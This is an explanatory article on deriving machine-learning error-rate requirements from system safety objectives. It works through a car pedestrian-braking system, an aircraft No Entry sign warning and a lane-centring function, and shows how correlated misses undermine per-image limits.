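# Deriving Machine-Learning Metrics from Safety Requirements, and Whether Model Confidence Tracks Safety

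## What safety requirements, metrics and confidence scores are

A safety requirement specifies what a system or one of its parts must do, and how reliably, to keep a known danger acceptably rare. Engineers have long written such requirements for brakes, valves and flight controls. In machine learning, a metric is a score from running a trained model on test data, such as the share of images it labels correctly. Safety engineers start from the ways a system can hurt people and work down to its parts, while machine-learning engineers start from a set of data and try to improve the score. Engineers have to combine the two approaches when a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer) helps to steer a car or land an aircraft.

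### From a hazard to a test score

SMIRK, a research system that brakes a car for pedestrians, illustrates the whole process of deriving machine-learning metrics from safety requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the system with its safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. Its operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions in which a system has to work, is deliberately easy: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

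The team held a workshop with people from every organisation on the project and identified two hazards, or ways the system's behaviour could lead to harm. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake for no reason, which the team called ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The team used these hazards to write one safety goal for the whole car: brake automatically if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" addresses missed pedestrians, and the "only if" addresses ghost braking.

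A goal for the car has to be translated into requirements for the network. In SMIRK, a radar detects objects and software calculates the time to collision, then a camera model classifies whether the object is a person. A second network, part of what the team call a safety cage, flags images that look unlike the training data. This division let the team write technical safety requirements for the ML component, which here means the trained models and the processing before and after them. The component must recognise a pedestrian whenever the predicted collision is less than four seconds away, and it must reject input that does not resemble its training data.

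The next step was to set numerical requirements. Within 80 metres, the component must find 93% of pedestrians and raise no more than one false alarm per thousand images. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. It must miss the pedestrian no more than once in 99% of runs of five consecutive images. It must also locate a person to within 50 centimetres and process ten images a second.

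Semcon, an engineering company, led the model's training with support from the research institute RISE. Engineers from another firm, Infotiv, who had not worked on the training, led the final testing on images the developers had never used. They measured 94.4% found, 3.2% missed and 0.015% false alarms, all within the limits. Whether the component met the run-of-five target is less clear. Two or more misses occurred in 2.3% of runs, which is within the 3% limit in the results table but above the 1% limit in the target's wording.

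The team took the 93% figure from a worked example in AMLAS, safety guidance from the University of York, and then checked in simulation that it was good enough for SMIRK. Their rationale does not derive the figure from a tolerable number of collisions.

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues came closer to a derivation in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), whose requirements Borg's team largely adapted. Their car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They assumed a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by 20 km/h each second, and concluded that the car must detect the pedestrian from 50 metres away. Braking takes three seconds and 25 metres, which leaves a second and a half for detecting and deciding. They allowed one missed frame in five because the next part of the system filters out changes that last a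 single frame.

Gauerhof and colleagues then scored a real detector with the field's usual measure, the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm levels. It was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. These scores are poor, but they do not show whether the detector meets the one-in-five requirement, because scattered misses and long runs of consecutive misses can produce the same average. They had no set-up for testing sequences and left that requirement open.

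A requirement can also be derived from a rate for the whole vehicle. Hawkins (2025) does this for a stop sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Safety analysts first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable. This rate and the number of signs a car meets over that distance give the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The system architect then works out how many frames with a detection the car needs for each sign, and the network is required to detect the sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres. Hawkins describes the last step without showing the arithmetic.

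### Contracts in place of a full specification

None of these requirements lists the correct output for every possible image, and none could. This makes older safety practice hard to apply. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) pointed out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, assumes that engineers specify a component fully and verify each refinement against the specification. In machine learning, a training set replaces the specification, and a training set is always incomplete. They also noted that a complete written definition of a category like "pedestrian" may not exist, because people seem to grasp such categories partly through rules and partly through examples. A developer can still use partial rules, such as that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, to discard some false alarms.

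Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, answered with an idea from software engineering, the contract. The ideal would be a model M that gives the true answer for every input i. They replace it with a weaker demand:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

A safety requirement can be written as a contract: for every input in the domain I, if the assumptions A hold, the model's output must satisfy the guarantees G. The assumptions might be daylight and a clean lens, and the guarantees might allow a box around a pedestrian to be a few pixels off. The contract doesn't apply when the assumptions fail, so someone has to argue separately that the assumptions hold on the road.

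According to Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, the guarantee "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is not specific enough. Developers also have to settle what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden the pedestrian can be, and how many wrong answers in a row the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe. The form of a guarantee also leaves the quantities open. In the pedestrian example that Burton and colleagues give, the permitted rates of misses and false alarms are variables with no values assigned.

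No real model satisfies such a contract on every input, so Burton makes the requirement probabilistic. Among inputs that satisfy the assumptions, weighted by how often each occurs in operation, the share for which the model also satisfies the guarantees must reach an acceptance criterion, AC.

$$P(G \mid A) \ge AC$$

In practice, testers measure the failure rate on a sample, which matches the real rate only if the sample has the same mix of conditions as the road. In an invented example, a detector fails on 1% of midday images and 10% of dusk images. If 10% of the test images are from dusk and the rest are from midday, it fails on 1.9% of them. If 30% of the images in service are from dusk, the same detector fails on 3.7%. Burton argues that nobody knows the true mix for something as varied as driving, so every such failure rate is an approximation.

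### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Most metrics start from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts a model's answers by what the model reported and what was actually there. Suppose two detectors each check 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a pedestrian.

| | Silent detector | Eager detector |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present, reported (true positive) | 0 | 90 |
| Pedestrian present, not reported (miss, or false negative) | 100 | 10 |
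| No pedestrian, reported (false alarm, or false positive) | 0 | 190 |
| No pedestrian, not reported (true negative) | 9,900 | 9,710 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 98% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% |
| Precision | undefined | 32% |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. A detector that never reports a pedestrian scores 99% if 99% of the images are empty, while one that finds 90 of the 100 pedestrians but also makes false reports can score lower. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the model finds, which is 0% for the first detector and 90% for the second. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 90 out of 280 for the second detector, and it matters because false reports can cause ghost braking.

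A metric with the right name can still have the wrong denominator. Borg and colleagues divide misses by all images, including those with nobody in them. About 97% of their images contain a pedestrian, so dividing by only those images would give almost the same result. In the table above, however, their formula gives the silent detector a miss rate of 100 in 10,000, or 1%, well below SMIRK's limit of 7%.

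For detectors that draw boxes, true negatives have no meaningful count, because an image holds a practically endless number of places with no pedestrian and no box. SMIRK's developers therefore use false alarms per image. They also need a rule for when a predicted box is close enough to the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box counts as a hit if this value is 0.5 or more.

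The model gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system acts only on boxes that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold generally removes false alarms and adds misses. SMIRK's developers set theirs at 0.448, the value that gave one false alarm per thousand images on their validation data. A score can be read as the probability that a detection is correct only if it is calibrated, so that about 80% of detections at 0.8, for instance, are correct. SMIRK's developers chose the threshold by counting errors, so it does not mean that a box at 0.448 has a 44.8% chance of being right.

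Average precision summarizes a model's performance over all confidence thresholds. Suppose an image set contains two pedestrians and a model returns three boxes: a correct one with confidence 0.9, a wrong one with 0.7 and a correct one with 0.6. At a threshold of 0.9, the model finds one of the two pedestrians with a precision of 1. At 0.6, it finds both with a precision of two thirds. The average precision is the mean of these two precisions, about 0.83. When there are several kinds of object, developers average this figure over the kinds and call the result mean average precision, or mAP.

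Average precision summarises performance across thresholds, but a car in service runs at only one. In SMIRK, the version with the higher average precision broke the limit on false alarms. On the verification images within 80 metres, the detector alone had an average precision of 0.9945 but gave 0.21 false alarms per hundred images, twice the limit. Adding the safety cage cut false alarms to 0.015 per hundred, well inside the limit, and lowered average precision to 0.988. The cage also raised the number of misses from 210 to 2,972, which was still within the generous 7% allowance.

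### A good component in an unsafe system, and the reverse

All these scores describe the component, but harm happens at the level of the car, and there is no fixed ratio between component errors and harm. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the chain of events used in ISO 21448, a newer road-vehicle standard: a condition on the road triggers a weakness in the model, the model gives a wrong output, and that output may or may not lead to hazardous behaviour. For example, if a network mistakes a stop sign it has never seen for a different sign that also orders drivers to stop, the label is wrong but the car still stops. Ordinary training and scoring give every example the same weight, whereas safety work gives more weight to errors with worse consequences.

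SMIRK provides examples in both directions. Some of its "false alarms" were boxes around real pedestrians, often children far away, that overlapped too little with the true box to count as correct. Braking for them would have been right. The team also ran 25 scenarios in which the simulated car was on course to hit a pedestrian. Every time, the component recognised the pedestrian at the first possible frame and SMIRK braked, but two scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car moving at 16 metres per second, and braking barely slowed the car. Only a lower speed or an earlier warning could have prevented that collision, even with a perfect detection score.

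### What the standards require, and where they stand

None of the standards discussed here sets a performance threshold that a neural network must meet. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a software bug. It grades the risk from A to D and prescribes stricter development methods as the grade rises, but sets no error rate for a trained model. The 2018 edition still applies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing a third edition and, as of October 2026, lists one of its parts as a draft international standard.

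ISO 21448 covers the case that matters most for machine learning, in which nothing is broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. ISO (2022) calls this "safety of the intended functionality". Developers must set quantitative acceptance criteria, and validation targets to show that they have met those criteria. They choose the values themselves and have to defend them. ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision in October 2025, and a second edition has been at the working-draft stage since July 2026.

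ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 (ISO, 2024), deals directly with AI in road vehicles. A PAS is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. As Hawkins explains, developers must trace each requirement on the AI system to a safety requirement set outside that system, a stated assumption or critical scenario, or a possible cause of failure. They must justify that the requirements are reasonable, and tell the designers of the whole vehicle if the AI system meets them for only some of its inputs. The 95% and the 80 metres in the stop-sign example come from the developer's own analysis. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026 and lists two preliminary projects for a successor as abandoned.

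Aviation is further behind in its published standards. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is guidance and leaves applicants to define their own performance metrics. The industry standard that should supply detailed methods is still unfinished. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114, has worked on it since 2019 under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now shows a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

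So a developer who follows all of these documents must still produce the numbers and persuade an assessor that they are the right ones. How can a developer derive an error rate that a network can be trained and tested against from a tolerable accident rate? Once that error rate is set, can accuracy and the model's own confidence, which are easy to obtain, serve as proxies for the safety of the whole system?

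## From a permitted failure rate to an error rate per image: an aircraft braking example

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives an error rate per image from a failure rate that regulators accept for an aircraft function. EASA proposes that developers connect safety objectives to a model's metrics but does not explain how. Pai, who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, wanted to fill this gap in the aviation guidance. Parts of the work have already informed the joint committee drafting ED-324, and EUROCAE plans a companion document on use cases for June 2027.

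The example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) analysed its safety in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, and Pai later revised both the design and the analysis.

### Twelve images in just over a second

No Entry signs mark airport areas that taxiing aircraft must not enter. A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for such a sign. A simple rule then confirms a sign if enough of the network's last 12 answers are detections, in any order. The ML component consists of the network, this rule and the image preprocessing. When the component confirms a sign, a braking controller warns the crew through the flight warning system. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the warning.

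The number 12 depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. Pai takes it from the earlier study without repeating the derivation, but it can be roughly reconstructed from the inputs. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to detect a sign from 85 metres away. If the pilot needs three seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 metres before braking and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves 19 metres for detection, which the aircraft covers in about 1.2 seconds. The network therefore has to process roughly ten images a second to process 12 in time.

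### The detector's share of the permitted failures

Aviation engineers grade each possible failure by the worst effect it could credibly have, and each grade has a safety objective, which is the highest acceptable probability of the failure. Dmitriev and colleagues graded a malfunction of the warning as minor, meaning it could at worst slightly reduce the safety margin or slightly increase the crew's workload. The objective for minor failures is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, which Pai cites from *AC 23 1309 1E*, US Federal Aviation Administration guidance on small aeroplanes.

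This objective is lenient because the pilot is still supposed to see the sign and slow down. The warning is a backup for a distracted crew. The same kind of network could have to meet a far stricter objective in another role. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean on neural networks in aircraft, grades the failures of a camera system that detects other aircraft. If the system stops working unnoticed while another aircraft is a threat, the report classifies the failure as hazardous with a pilot on board and catastrophic on an autonomous aircraft.

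Pai divides the objective among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches down into its possible causes. The unwanted event is a malfunction of the warning, either a warning without a sign or a sign without a warning. The flight warning system or the braking controller could cause it, and the controller could go wrong because of a hardware fault or incorrect output from the ML component. The system has no backup channel, so a fault in any one element is enough to cause the malfunction. When faults are rare, their probabilities roughly add up, so each element can be allowed only a share of the total failure rate.

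Pai also corrects the earlier tree, in which Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, as if the equipment had stopped working. A warning can fail to appear even when every device is running normally, because the network did not recognise the sign.

At a permitted failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per hour, a four-hour flight has a total budget of 4 in 1,000. The earlier study gave a tenth of this, 4 in 10,000, to missed signs. It assumed that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight, so it halved the figure to 2 in 10,000. Pai keeps this number but states it per taxi operation. Strictly, the halving makes it a limit per sign, but the two are equivalent if the aircraft meets one sign while taxiing out and one while taxiing in.

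Putting a neural network into this kind of tree breaks with normal practice. Aviation engineers calculate failure probabilities for hardware. For software they set a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously the developers must work, and they avoid assigning a probability at all. A program does not wear out, and it repeats the same mistake every time the same input comes up. A trained network that has stopped learning behaves in the same way. Pai argues that it can still have a failure probability, because chance decides which images it meets:

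$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y]\,\Pr(x)$$

Here f(x) is the network's answer to image x, and y is the correct answer. The term in bold is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(x) is how often the image occurs in operation. The sum is the share of images, weighted by frequency, that the network gets wrong.

### From 2 in 10,000 to one miss in ten

The component may now fail to confirm a sign in 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. What does that allow the network on a single image? Pai treats the 12 answers as 12 tosses of the same biased coin: every image of a sign has the same probability p of a miss, and no answer affects another. The probability of exactly m misses is then

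$$\Pr(M = m) = \binom{12}{m}\, p^{m} (1-p)^{12-m}$$

The last two factors give the probability of one particular pattern, such as misses on the first m images and detections on the rest. The bracketed term counts the patterns with m misses. If the rule needs at least six detections, seven misses are enough to suppress the warning:

$$\Pr(\text{no confirmation}) = \sum_{m=7}^{12} \binom{12}{m}\, p^{m} (1-p)^{12-m}$$

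Suppose the network misses 10% of images. Each pattern of seven misses and five detections has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 in 100 million. The 792 such patterns have a combined probability of 4.7 in 100,000. Eight or more misses add another 0.3 in 100,000. The component therefore fails to confirm about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of what the objective allows.

The failure rate reaches the objective when the network misses about 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10% and keeps the difference as a margin. Changing the number of detections needed also changes the limit:

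| Detections needed, out of 12 | Misses that suppress the warning | Highest miss rate per image that meets the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 17.3% |
| 6 | 7 | 12.4% |
| 7 | 6 | 8.3% |

These values come from solving the formula. Pai reads slightly higher ones, 17.7% and 8.7%, off a graph for the top and bottom rows.

The limit depends little on the objective. If the objective were ten times stricter, at 2 in 100,000, the highest tolerable miss rate with six detections would fall only from 12.4% to just under 9%. This is because the warning fails only after at least seven misses, and the probability of seven independent misses contains p to the seventh power. A small improvement on single images therefore greatly improves the component, and a disagreement over the exact share in the fault tree would hardly change the network's target.

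Dmitriev and colleagues had derived looser numbers for the same system, a miss rate of up to 19% with five detections needed. According to Pai, they used the Poisson distribution, a common approximation for counts of rare events, and acknowledged that the binomial would be more precise. Under the binomial formula, these numbers give a failure rate of 4.0 in 10,000, which is twice the objective of 2 in 10,000 and about equal to the budget before it was halved for two signs.

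### The ten requirements

Pai writes the result as ten requirements, several of which state the same limit in two ways:

| Number | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ML component | Fails to detect a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations |
| 2 | ML component | Detects a sign with a probability of at least 0.9998 |
| 3 | Confirmation rule | Confirms a sign when at least 6 of 12 answers are detections |
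| 4 | Confirmation rule | Does not confirm when at least 7 of 12 are misses |
| 5 | Network | Misses a sign in at most 10% of images |
| 6 | Network | Detects a sign in at least 90% of images |
| 7 | Network | Has a miss ratio of at most 0.187 within a group of 12 images |
| 8 | Network | Has a generalisation error of at most 0.124 |
| 9 | Network, on test data | Has a false negative rate of at most 0.1 |
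| 10 | Network, on test data | Has a recall of at least 0.9 |

A developer can train and test a network against the last of these. Recall of 0.9 is an ordinary machine-learning target, but here, unlike SMIRK's 93%, it is calculated from a tolerable failure rate.

Requirement 7 is harder to interpret. At a miss rate of 10%, the average number of misses in 12 images is 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1.04. Pai adds the two and divides by 12 to get 0.187, which allows two whole misses in 12 images. But a network with independent misses at the permitted 10% has three or more misses in about 11% of groups, and the confirmation rule can tolerate six. If this limit applied to every group of 12, it would rule out a network that meets the other requirements, so a developer would have to agree with the assessor on how to apply it.

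Requirement 8 links the safety calculation to machine-learning theory. Generalisation error is the average loss that a model would incur over all the inputs it could meet, where a loss is a penalty for each answer. Under zero-one loss, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. If a network gets 10 images wrong out of 100, its average loss is 0.1, which is also its share of wrong answers. Pai proves that the two are equal in general for a model that chooses between two answers:

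$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y]\big] = \Pr(f(x) \neq y)$$

The 12.4% limit is therefore also a limit on generalisation error, so the theory of how models perform on unseen data applies to it. Pai uses that theory to estimate, for example, that a test needs about 26,000 independent images.

The equality holds only if both sides refer to the same distribution of inputs. For the safety objective, that distribution must be the mix of airports, weather, light and viewing angles that the aircraft will meet. As with the midday and dusk images earlier, a test set with a different mix gives a misleading error rate. The mix must also stay stable for as long as the objective applies. Pai would also include abnormal and extreme inputs, and count a model's fragility on them as part of the same error. How to measure that part remains a question for later research.

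### Warnings without a sign

None of the ten requirements limits false alarms. Pai considers only taxi operations in which a No Entry sign is present, and assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for one. The fault tree does include false confirmation of a sign, but the calculation assigns the detector's entire permitted failure rate of 2 in 10,000 to misses. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be" and suggests a model with more than two outcomes per image as a next step.

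Splitting the budget evenly would lower the limit on misses only from 12.4% to about 11.1%, so the 10% requirement would still be strict enough. False alarms could still be the harder problem, because an aircraft spends most of its taxi time with no such sign in view. If a network wrongly reported a sign in 10% of empty images, independently, then 5.4 of 10,000 groups of 12 images would contain six or more false detections. That rate is already above the budget. Ten minutes of taxiing contain about 490 separate groups, so almost one taxi in four would produce a false warning. A developer could lower this rate by requiring more detections, but would then need a stricter limit on misses, as the table of thresholds shows.

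### When misses come in runs

The binomial formula requires the 12 answers to be independent. Pai acknowledges that they are not, because the images form a correlated series. The images show the same sign in the same light within about 1.2 seconds, so if low sun washes out the sign in one image, it probably does so in the next.

How much this matters depends on why a network misses a sign. EASA and Daedalean distinguish two situations in *CoDANN II*. An error can be specific to one image, so that changing a single pixel would correct it. An error on the next frame is then no more likely than usual. The network may also be working in conditions that are harder or were rare in its training data. An error on one frame then makes another more likely, and the system gets a sequence of poor answers.

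Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network finds every sign in 90% of approaches and misses the sign in every image of the other 10%, perhaps because the signs are backlit. Its miss rate per image is exactly 10% and its recall is 0.9, but it gives no warning in one approach out of ten, which is 500 times the objective.

Real detectors should fall somewhere between this case and full independence. A beta-binomial model covers the range between them. It gives each approach its own miss rate, drawn at random from a beta distribution, and treats the 12 images as independent at that rate. Some approaches are then easy and others hard, as they would be at a real airport. The calculation that follows is this reference's own and does not appear in Pai's paper. The probability of m misses becomes

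$$\Pr(M = m) = \binom{12}{m}\,\frac{B(m+a,\; 12-m+b)}{B(a,b)}$$

where B is the beta function, and a and b set the shape of the distribution. The average miss rate is a/(a+b), and the correlation between any two images of the same approach is 1/(a+b+1). An average of 10% and a correlation of 0.2 require a = 0.4 and b = 3.6. Adding up the terms from seven to 12 misses gives a failure rate of 2.6%, about 130 times the objective.

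With a correlation of 0.2, if the network has missed one image, the chance that it also misses any other image in the same approach is 28% instead of 10%. The network does very well in most approaches, but in about 2.3% of them its miss rate is above one half, and these account for most of the failures. The table keeps the average miss rate at 10% and changes only the correlation.

| Correlation between two images | Chance of a miss, given another miss in the same approach | Approaches with no warning | Multiple of the objective |
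|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.005% | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 11% | 0.018% | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 14.5% | 0.22% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.81% | 41 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 2.6% | 130 |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 500 |

The 10% requirement meets the objective only if the correlation is no more than about 0.011. At a correlation of 0.2, the network could miss no more than about one image in 700. These figures are illustrative, because Pai reports no measured correlation for the sign detector, and a different distribution of easy and hard approaches would change them. Still, even a weak correlation has a much larger effect than the margin between 10% and 12.4%.

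The same thing happens in any system that tolerates a few misses but fails after many. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If the detector missed 10% of frames independently, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 1 in 100 trillion. With a correlation of 0.2 under the same beta-binomial model, it would be about 1 in 7,400.

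### What testing on real sequences can repair

Pai replies that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that developers must not use it to show that a network meets them. They must instead test the component on real, correlated image sequences. Pai also argues that random misses lie between two extremes, a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. On this view the requirements describe the worst tolerable behaviour, and they satisfy the objective "by construction".

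The reply works for Requirement 1, which limits how often the component fails to detect a sign in a taxi operation. If a developer shows on real sequences that this happens in fewer than 2 in 10,000 operations, it doesn't matter how the misses are distributed, because the measured rate already includes the effect of any correlation between them.

It does not work for the limits on single images. A network can meet Requirements 5, 6, 9 and 10 on real sequences and still break Requirement 1, as the backlit signs show. The argument about extremes does not help. A network whose misses cluster also lies between always right and always wrong, but it does worse than one whose misses are random. The per-image limits meet the objective by construction only if the misses are independent, or very nearly so.

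A network can also be safe with a recall below 0.9. For example, a network might always miss a distant sign in the first six images and always find it in the last six, when the sign looks larger. Its recall would be only 0.5, but the rule would confirm the sign every time. So a recall of 0.9 is a sensible target for training, but an assessor cannot tell from that number alone whether the component meets its objective.

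Testing Requirement 1 directly takes much more work. All 12 images from one approach count as a single trial, and the permitted failure rate is so low that a developer needs many thousands of separate approaches, under the mix of conditions aircraft will meet. The 26,000 independent images in Pai's estimate are enough only to measure the miss rate per image.

Developers can look for clustering before they have that much data. EASA and Daedalean recommend measuring the average error separately for different operating conditions, because a good overall average can hide poor performance in some of them. For the sign detector, this could mean separate miss rates for low sun, rain and worn signs. Developers can also allow for correlation when they plan the tests. Berk et al. (2017) do this for the sensors of automated cars, using a statistical method that accounts for environmental conditions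 and dependence among perception errors.

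## Setting requirements for errors that last: a lane-centring example

The aircraft component tolerates a few misses among 12 images, but its limits for single images do not prevent several misses in a row. Engineers can also specify in the requirement how long an error may last. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does this for a function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane.

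The case study builds on AMLAS, the University of York's process for making a safety case for an ML component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the process into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. During scoping, engineers state what the component must do without mentioning any machine-learning metric. In the requirements stage, they translate this into performance and robustness requirements that a developer can test. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) reviewed the literature in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and concluded that AMLAS lacks detailed guidance on how to structure these requirements and show that they trace back to the system's requirements. The lane-centring study tries to provide that guidance.

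### From a lane to a number of frames

The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 metres per second, about 112 km/h, in a 3.7-metre lane on a US highway. A neural network finds the lane markings in camera images. A tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. Overtaking is out of scope.

The system must keep the whole car inside a safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour. This is 100,000 times stricter than the objective for the aircraft warning. Shahbeigi and colleagues give the perception part a little under half of this budget, 4.7 in a billion per hour, and set two requirements for it:

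- The error in the car's estimated lateral position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames.
- When the tracker has no current detections, it may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds.

The second limit is later given as 94 frames, which implies a camera that records 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres. A centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres to spare. Shahbeigi and colleagues take the 0.66 metres from a calculation of the safe drivable area, but leave the full derivations to a later paper.

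### What the requirement has to state

Engineers often write requirements with a template so that nobody forgets a part. A common one is EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. An EARS requirement for this network might be, "The network shall pass the lane positions to the tracker whenever markings are visible." That requirement doesn't specify how accurate the positions must be or how often the network may get them wrong. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore propose a template with eight fields. The last column of the table shows how to fill it in for the position requirement above.

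| Field | What it states | Lane-centring example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD in which the requirement applies | The whole ODD |
| Condition | What has to be true for it to apply | None |
| Metric | The quantity to measure | Error in lateral position |
| Relation | How to compare the metric with the limit | Must not exceed |
| Acceptance criteria | The limit | 0.66 metres |
| Input number | The inputs over which to judge it | More than 143 consecutive frames |
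| Probability of failure | How often the component may break it | 4.7 in a billion per hour |
| Confidence | How certain it must be that the requirement holds | Left to later work |

The "confidence" in the last row is unrelated to a model's confidence score. Most machine-learning targets lack the input number field. SMIRK's 93% target, for example, has a metric and a limit but does not address runs of misses.

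The York template extends that of FRET, a NASA tool that turns requirements written in restricted English into logical formulas. FRET could not express probabilities until *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) added a field for them to the existing six: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. An engineer could now write the lane limit roughly as: "Upon an error above 0.66 metres, perception shall, with at least a given probability, within 143 ticks (time steps) satisfy an error of 0.66 metres or less." This probability applies each time a large error begins, whereas the York limit is per hour, so the engineer would also need to know how often large errors begin.

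Anyone who writes a probabilistic requirement must decide which part of it the probability applies to. The detector described earlier, which never reports a pedestrian, obeys the rule "if there is a pedestrian, report it" in the 99% of images without pedestrians. It therefore scores 99% if the probability applies to the whole rule, but zero if the probability applies only to reporting a pedestrian who is present. Partly for this reason, Mavridou and colleagues put the probability after the condition.

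### From 143 frames to an accuracy of 0.889

The developer of the network receives four numerical requirements:

| Metric | Required value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 0.889 |
| Recall | Above 0.910 |
| Precision | Above 0.995 |
| Mean squared error of the detected lane positions | Below 0.66 |

To get the accuracy figure, Shahbeigi and colleagues first set aside systematic failures, which are triggered every time by a particular input or a gap in the training data. Such a failure can be certain to persist, so no permitted failure rate can cover it. Developers have to remove these failures, and if they find a reproducible one during validation, they must repeat the safety process.

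Some errors tend to persist because consecutive images look alike. For these, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the probability of failure grows by 5% with every frame, and require the cumulative probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 in 10 billion. They conclude that the initial failure probability must be below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973.

They do not print the formula. The checks from here on are this reference's own. Multiplying the 143 growing probabilities together reproduces their result:

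$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} 1.05^{\,i}\,p \;=\; 1.05^{10153}\,p^{143} \;\le\; 6\times 10^{-10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le 0.027$$

The calculation lets the failure probability grow without limit. Starting at 0.027, it passes 1 after about 74 frames and reaches 27 by the last one. Values above 1 are impossible and make the product far too large, so the bound on p is far too strict. If the probability is capped at 1, it can start at 0.24. If there is no growth and the frames are independent, the network can be wrong 86% of the time and still meet the requirement, because even likely errors will very rarely occur 143 times in a row by chance.

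The growth rate is an assumption that no measurement in the case study supports. The next table shows how much the answer changes when the growth rate changes.

| Growth per frame | Highest initial failure probability, published method | The same, with probabilities capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86% | 86% |
| 1% | 43% | 52% |
| 2% | 21% | 40% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 14% |

The safety target matters much less. Shahbeigi and colleagues do not explain how 4.7 in a billion per hour becomes 6 in 10 billion over 143 frames. An hour contains about 2,500 groups of 143 frames. If each could fail with that probability, the hourly rate would be about 1.5 in a million, about 320 times the limit. Yet making the target 320 times stricter lowers the published bound only from 0.027 to 0.026, and the capped one from 0.24 to 0.20. This kind of check shows a developer where to focus, in this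 case on measuring how errors persist.

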